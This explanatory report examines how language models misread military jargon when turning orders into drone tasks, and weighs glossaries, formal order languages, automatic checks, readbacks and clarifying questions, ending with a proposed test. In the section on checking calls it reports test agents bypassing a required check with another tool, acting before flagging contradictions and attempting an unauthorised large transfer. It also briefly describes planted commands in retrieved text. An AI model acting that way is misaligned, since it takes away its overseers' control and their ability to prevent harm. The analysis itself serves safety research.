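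Transcription errors alone can ruin an order. On aviation speech in Singaporean accents, standard software had word error rates of up to 107.8%. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts added words as well as wrong and missing ones, as a share of the words spoken. Training on local speech and terms reduced it to 23.45%, or nearly one error for every four words. Many of those errors may be harmless, and a language model can repair some of them from context, but an error in a call sign or a height could change the task. The evaluation covers transcription, speech synthesis and the grading of trainees, but doesn't report how often the system chose the right command.

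Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes a military product called Fury, which turns a request into a mission plan, waits for a person to approve it and then writes instructions for each vehicle. The description gives no error rate.

There may not be much field data to publish. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 52 drone developers from 15 countries. Only 21 had tried to use language models, and about 19% of those (four teams) had deployed the result. 83% preferred to have a model assist on board instead of controlling the drone directly. Armed forces may have records, but none seems to be public.

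### Incidents involving people

No one has publicly confirmed a case of a language model misreading a military term and sending a machine on the wrong task. In the closest known incident, in the spring of 2026 during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) revealed that the report was false and had come from an AI chatbot. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", according to Ruberry's *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (2026).

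Сизов's *Глюки ШІ мало не спровокували військову операцію США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot to combine public data with secret signals intelligence. The chatbot misidentified what was on the ship's cargo list, and the analyst then had it turn its findings into an official-looking report, which went up the chain of command. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the error.

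The incident followed the pattern of a silent error. The wrong reading was plausible, and the second use of the chatbot put it in a format that people trusted. The incident isn't evidence about jargon, because the public accounts don't attribute the error to an abbreviation or a code on the cargo list. People stopped the operation, but only at the last minute, and they would have much less time to stop a drone that acts within seconds of receiving an order.

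Air traffic control is a better analogy for orders, because controllers and pilots also use short, fixed phrases over the radio, often in a second language. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a NASA survey in which miscommunication played some part in about 80% of aviation incidents and accidents. The share of instructions that pilots misunderstand must be far smaller, since most flights land without incident.

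Deng and colleagues also cite the collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024. A controller told the crew of a coast guard plane that they were "number one" and should taxi to the holding point, a place to wait beside the runway. "Number one" meant first in the queue for departure. The crew took it as permission to enter the runway, where a landing airliner hit their plane. Five of the six people on the coast guard plane died.

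No language model was involved, and accidents like this usually have several causes. But the transcript released by Japan's transport ministry shows that the crew repeated the instruction correctly, including the words "number one", so the controller could not tell from their reply that they had misunderstood it. Raven could likewise repeat "watch the CP" correctly and still go to the command post by mistake.

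## Which safeguards reduce these errors, and at what cost?

A current glossary can prevent many misreadings, and a readback in plain words can expose some of the rest. Checks on allowed values stop malformed or forbidden tasks but miss permitted tasks that the sender didn't want. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these safeguards reduces tasking errors on real military orders, so most of the evidence comes from civilian tests.

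### Supplying the glossary

*Golden-Retriever* (2024) describes a system that searches industrial documents and gives a model definitions of jargon when it needs them. Software picks out the jargon in a user's question, looks up each term in a dictionary and adds the full names, descriptions and notes to the question. The system then searches for documents and answers. It builds the database query from a fixed template, because a query written by a language model might be wrong or unsafe. A tasking system could treat an order the same way, so that "GRANITE" would reach the model with a note that it means bridge 2.

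Adding glossary entries to the prompt takes little computing time. If each entry is about 50 tokens, twenty entries add 1,000 tokens, which the light laptop in EdgeRunner AI's tests would process in about three seconds. The larger burden is labour, because someone has to keep the glossary current and get it to every vehicle, including those out of radio contact.

The weak point is recognizing which words are jargon. "CP" clearly needs a definition, but the software may miss "secure" and "repeat" because they look like ordinary words. It could look up every word, but then "check the bridge" would bring up the entry for "check" as a turn in flight. Entries therefore need notes on when the military meaning applies, such as "only before a number and a direction".

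If a glossary entry is missing, the model will probably fall back on the everyday meaning or guess. Some entries are missing because nobody wrote them down. Freestone points out in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, an Australian Army Research Centre paper, that a user can define a term during a session, but the model loses the definition when the session ends. If an officer says "call that bridge GRANITE from now on", the system has to save the definition in the mission file.

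Outdated entries are harder to notice because the lookup still succeeds. For example, a list that predates the 2025 brevity edition would give the old meaning of "rifle". Software can check the date of each vehicle's list against the headquarters copy before a mission, but not after an enemy has jammed the link.

When two nations define a word differently, the safest course is for ordinary software to count the definitions that could apply and stop if there is more than one. Leaving the conflict to the model is risky, judging by *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the model should carry out one but refuse or ask a question about the other. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

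The hardest pairs involved conflicting evidence, such as a file whose own record gave its version as 2024 while an official registry listed it as 2025. Models handled 28% of these pairs correctly on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, handled 40%. An order whose code word appears in two brigades' lists would pose much the same problem.

Counting a term's glossary entries won't reveal conflicting definitions if the system has loaded only one nation's glossary. If a Polish officer orders robots to "secure" a bridge, software that has only the American definition can't detect that the officer may mean something different. Either the order has to be labeled with the sender's army, or the coalition has to agree in advance whose definitions apply.

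A glossary may also make a model less likely to ask about terms the glossary doesn't cover. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) put 1,000 questions to ten models, with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages raised average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. But they also reduced the number of clarifying questions, and even without the passages, the models that asked most did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that they can answer. These models are old, and encyclopedia passages aren't glossary entries, but a developer who adds a glossary should check that the system still asks when two meanings fit.

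An adversary could also attack the glossary. Freestone explains that language models don't reliably separate data from instructions, so an adversary can plant commands in text that a model will retrieve. Someone with access to the mission file could mislead the model more simply by changing which bridge GRANITE stands for. Armed forces would have to protect the glossary as carefully as they protect the orders.

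### Writing orders in a formal language

A battle management language is a restricted language for orders, requests and reports that software can interpret unambiguously. Developers designed these languages to connect command systems with simulations. The languages are especially useful in coalitions, where each nation brings its own systems. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published one such language, called Coalition Battle Management Language. Blais, Reece and Ruth (2019) described work on a successor, C2SIM, that would replace both that language and a separate one for setting up simulated scenarios.

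*C2SIM Specification*, a summary from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists two standards dated 2020, a main one and an extension for land operations. They are based on an ontology, a formal list of the things a message can mention and how they relate. Software converts the ontology into a schema, a set of rules for the structure of messages, and checks each message against it. The standard specifies the information that systems exchange, but not how they send it.

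Orders in such languages traditionally answer five questions. This is a simplified version of the order "Secure the CP at GRANITE, weapons tight" (a real C2SIM message would use coded identifiers):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Robots 1 and 2 |
| What | Protect a site from damage or destruction |
| Where | Command post at bridge 2 |
| When | Now, until further orders |
| Why | So that headquarters can keep directing the battalion |

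The rule about when to fire would need another field. The spoken order contained neither a time nor a reason, so the officer has to supply them or the model has to make them up. The extra fields can help a reader catch errors. If the model had entered "destroy" under "what", the reader could see that it contradicted the reason. But a commander under fire may not have time to give reasons to a robot.

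Freestone describes the trade-off as flexibility and accessibility against precision and security. The Pentagon's Orchestrator is appealing because officers can use natural speech, and requiring them to learn a formal language would remove most of that benefit. The obvious compromise is for the officer to speak and a language model to fill in the form, which restores the convenience but also the risk of misreading.

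The form still helps, because each entry has a single published definition and software can show it to officers in their own languages. A Polish officer who meant "take the bridge" would see "protect a site" and could object before the robots moved. This depends on correct translations of the definitions, which linguists can prepare before the mission.

No one seems to have published an accuracy figure for language models that turn free-text military orders into C2SIM or its predecessor. Leading models did well in the spacecraft test in the previous section, which is an encouraging analogy. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes a similar design for groups of robots. The system translates a spoken or typed command if necessary, filters out unsafe requests and has a fine-tuned model write a behaviour tree, a branching plan of conditions and actions. A conventional program then checks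 that the plan contains only items on an approved list.

Freestone would go much further. He argues that natural language depends too much on context and shared assumptions to be a reliable way to command machines, however good the models become. He recommends using language models only for low-stakes office work and keeping agents away from systems that issue orders, which would rule out building the Orchestrator.

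Freestone's argument about the limits of language is strong, but it doesn't establish how often a good system would fail. He also lists translation as a low-stakes use, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument if the text is an order. Human listeners misunderstand orders too, but Freestone anticipates this objection and says that matching their error rate wouldn't be good enough. Without measured error rates for people or machines, neither side can settle the question.

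### Checking the call

Automatic checks can cover a tool call's format, its permitted values, the sender's authority and the vehicle's limits. They run in a fraction of a second and need human attention only when they reject something.

Stricter limits catch more mistakes. Suppose a mission file lists 40 places, and a drone has enough fuel to reach 12 of them, including the right one. If the model picked one of the 39 wrong places at random, a fuel check would reject it 72% of the time. But models confuse places with similar names or functions, such as two bridges on the same river, which may both be within range. The check would then catch a much smaller share of mistakes.

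Programs can also compare fields with each other, as in the earlier check on whether Raven could see its target. Someone has to write each rule, and overly strict rules may block an unusual order that the commander intended. If both bridges make sense in the order, no rule can identify the right one.

A required field can also lead a model to guess. *AgentAbstain* cites earlier research in which agents made up missing details instead of asking for them. If every order must name a location, the model will probably supply one even if the officer didn't. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing "unknown" as a value and having the program turn it into a question.

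The check must also run before any action and outside the model's control. In tests by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a flight before flagging that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed a required check by using a different tool. Three models attempted a $5 million transfer in a simulated bank, which failed only because the account lacked the money. A drone controller should hold the whole plan until conventional software has approved it, because the model may flag a mistake only after the drone has left, when it is too late to undo the launch.

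### Reading the order back in plain words

Soldiers already repeat orders over the radio, which catches misheard words but not misunderstood ones, as the Haneda collision showed. Freestone distinguishes this from a back brief, in which the receiver explains the order in other words. For "watch the CP until bingo", Raven's back brief might be "I will film the command post east of the river and fly home when fuel runs low". The officer meant the checkpoint and would easily hear the mistake, but could also tell that the software had understood "bingo". Freestone recommends back briefs as a minimum safeguard for agents that plan or schedule, but notes that they don't guarantee the machine will do what it described.

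Developers can reduce mismatches between the readback and the tool call by having ordinary software build the readback from the call. If the language model writes the readback from the order instead, it might put "checkpoint" in the readback and "command_post" in the call. The officer would then see a correct readback and approve it, without knowing that the call contains the wrong task.

Translating an order back into its original language can hide an error. In an earlier example, a Ukrainian officer's order to occupy Hill 215 became "Take altitude 215" in English. Software that translated this back into Ukrainian could easily produce the officer's original words, since "висота" means both "hill" and "altitude", and the officer would approve them. A readback built from the call would describe a climb to 215 metres, which no infantry officer would mistake for an attack on a hill. A map would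 also help, especially for someone who reads little English.

In the previous section's illustrative calculation, about 8% of six-term orders were sent with errors despite automatic checks. If readbacks in plain words exposed two-thirds of those errors, the figure would fall below 3%. The two-thirds is assumed, since nobody has measured it.

A 25-word readback takes about ten seconds to speak, and the officer needs a few more seconds to approve it. This delay is trivial for a single surveillance flight. But confirming separate orders to twenty drones, at fifteen seconds each, takes five minutes, which undermines the aim of having one person direct a whole fleet. Every transmission also adds to a crowded channel and may help an enemy locate the sender. To save time, software could group vehicles with the same task into one readback, or save spoken readbacks for armed tasks and show the rest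 on a screen.

### When should a model ask?

A readback costs time on every order, while a question costs time only when the model asks one. Let p be the probability that the model's best reading is right, L the harm of acting on a wrong reading, and C the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > C

Suppose the model is 98% sure it has understood an instruction, and asking a question does 1 unit of harm. If a mistake would waste a surveillance flight, which does 20 units of harm, the expected harm of going ahead is 0.4. That is less than the harm of asking, so the drone should go. If an armed drone could do 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 200 and the model should ask. This calculation depends on the model's confidence being accurate, and an overconfident model will ask too rarely.

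Models don't seem to apply anything like this rule on their own. The models Su and Cardie tested often recognised ambiguous questions when asked to classify them, in many cases 60% to 80% of the time, but almost always answered them when asked to answer. The newer models in *AgentAbstain* correctly refused or asked a question in about 59% of cases. They did so no more often when the task would change something (58.5%) than when it called only for a report (61.8%).

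The results also varied with the reason for holding back. The best paired score was 69% when the request left out a necessary detail, but 53% when it was ambiguous about the action. Models have improved since then, though getting better at completing tasks doesn't always make them better at holding back. Newer versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek got better at acting and worse at holding back, while newer Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back.

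The wording of the system's instructions also matters. *LHAW* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could ask its user for missing information. When the instructions described the user as sitting beside the model and waiting to help, the model passed 64.9% of the checkpoints in its tasks. When they described the user as a busy executive, it passed 56%, though it gained more from each question. A developer who wrote "the commander is busy" into a drone controller's instructions could make the model more likely to guess.

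*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions. A model trained to prefer relevant questions that the user could answer did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Whether the sender can answer also matters in the field. For example, a platoon leader who wants a drone to find an enemy gun can't tell it where the gun is.

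Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure the demand that questions place on people. Each question costs 1 unit, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being unnecessary:

cost = 1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

A language model scores each clarifying question out of 20 for readability and out of 10 for value, and a formula uses these scores to estimate the burden on the user. If "Do you mean the checkpoint or the command post?" scored 18 and 10, its burden would be 1.1 units. If "Please confirm all mission parameters" scored 8 and 2, its burden would be 2.4 units. The formula's weights are arbitrary, but when two conversations had the same number of questions, people agreed with the formula about which was more tiring 75% of the time.

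In a test of eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session when there was no limit. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward for completing tasks. When the model also checked each question against the user's earlier answers, that demand fell by another 13% with little loss of reward. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions, per unit of attention, as any other model.

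A shop might accept a small loss of reward to annoy its customers less, but an army should first find out which tasks failed, because they could include an attack on the wrong building. Zhang and colleagues didn't apply their limits to confirmations that the rules required. A military developer could likewise exempt every armed task and apply a limit only to surveillance and supply.

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat. The assistant asked half of them two such questions before it answered. Those people felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the answers and more often accepted them unchanged, including answers that broke one of their stated requirements.

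Participants were especially likely to miss an error close to what the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock personally or have someone else do it. An answer could fit that choice but still miss the requirement to finish within a week. Similarly, an officer who has just told Raven which bridge to circle might be less likely to notice that it plans to circle at the wrong height. The participants were civilians making low-stakes choices, so officers may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to show the officer the whole task again after they answer a question, rather than just thank them.

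### A test of tasking errors

According to CSIS, the number of benchmarking studies of language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon test models under mission-like conditions before it awards a contract and keep testing them after delivery. Neither proposal includes a test of whether a system understood an order.

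In such a test, an officer could choose a task from the system's list, record it privately, and then write or speak the order in the usual way. Two other members of the unit would read the order and the mission file and say what task they understood. If they disagreed with the sender, the order would go into a separate group of unclear orders, for which the system should ask a question. The testers would then compare the system's tool call with the recorded task, field by field.

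Each order in the main part would contain one specialised term, so that testers could attribute an error to an acronym, a brevity word, a doctrinal task verb or unit shorthand. The same officer would also write a version without the term. If a system made silent errors on 12% of the orders with shorthand and 5% of the plain versions, the shorthand would account for about 7 percentage points. A second part would use realistic orders with several terms. Testers should make up new code words for each round so that no model can have seen them in training.

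The paired design of *AgentAbstain* would stop a system from scoring well by always asking. One order, "Raven, anchor at GRANITE", could have several versions that differ only in the mission file:

| Mission file | Correct response | Silent error |
|---|---|---|
| GRANITE is bridge 2 | Circle bridge 2 | Circling anywhere else |
| No entry for GRANITE | Ask where it is | Circling a guessed location |
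| Two nations list different bridges | Ask which list applies | Picking either bridge |
| A newer entry replaces bridge 2 with bridge 4 | Circle bridge 4 | Circling bridge 2 |

Testers would count needless questions in the first or last version as delays, separately from wrong tasks. They would also count calls that the control program rejected.

The test could compare native English speakers, officers who use English as a second language, officers who give orders in Ukrainian, and officers who give orders in Korean. If twenty officers in each group each wrote fifteen orders for each type of term, there would be 300 orders for every combination of group and term type, and 4,800 in total. If none of the 300 orders in a combination led to a silent error, the true rate would be below 1% by the earlier calculation. That assumes the orders are independent, but orders from the same person tend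 to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would be greater. At five minutes per order, each officer would need five hours, plus time for the plain versions. Some orders should also go through a radio and speech-recognition software, for comparison with the typed versions.

The Australian Defence Force grades risks on five levels of consequence, which Freestone suggests dividing into low stakes (the first two) and high stakes (the rest). Officers could assign a level to each wrong task before the test begins. The examples here are invented:

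| Consequence | Example of a tasking error |
|---|---|
| Insignificant | A drone circles to the left instead of the right |
| Minor | A supply robot arrives ten minutes late |
| Moderate | Nobody watches a checkpoint for an hour |
| Major | A low flight reveals a patrol's position |
| Catastrophic | An armed drone attacks friendly troops |

The results should give the number of silent errors at each level, because a single weighted average could obscure one attack on friendly troops among hundreds of supply runs that arrived on time.

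Testers would run every order first with no safeguards, then add the glossary, the automatic checks and the readback one at a time. This would show which errors each safeguard stopped and how many seconds, questions and rejected orders it added. CSIS also recommends comparing performance on a task with and without AI. Soldiers would interpret the same orders unaided to provide the missing human baseline.

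The readback stage needs real officers, because a simulated user who always spots the mistake would make readback look more effective than it is. Most of the tasks they see should be correct, because if half were wrong, the officers would be far more alert than after a month of uneventful service. The test should also record how often they reject a correct task. According to the Federation of American Scientists, test pilots in a Pentagon programme on autonomous air combat often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

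A test result would apply only to the version tested. A new model, a revised glossary or a different ally could change the error rate, and there is no agreed interval for retesting. Rerunning a test set of a few hundred orders after every update would catch a large drop in accuracy but would probably miss a rare and deadly error.
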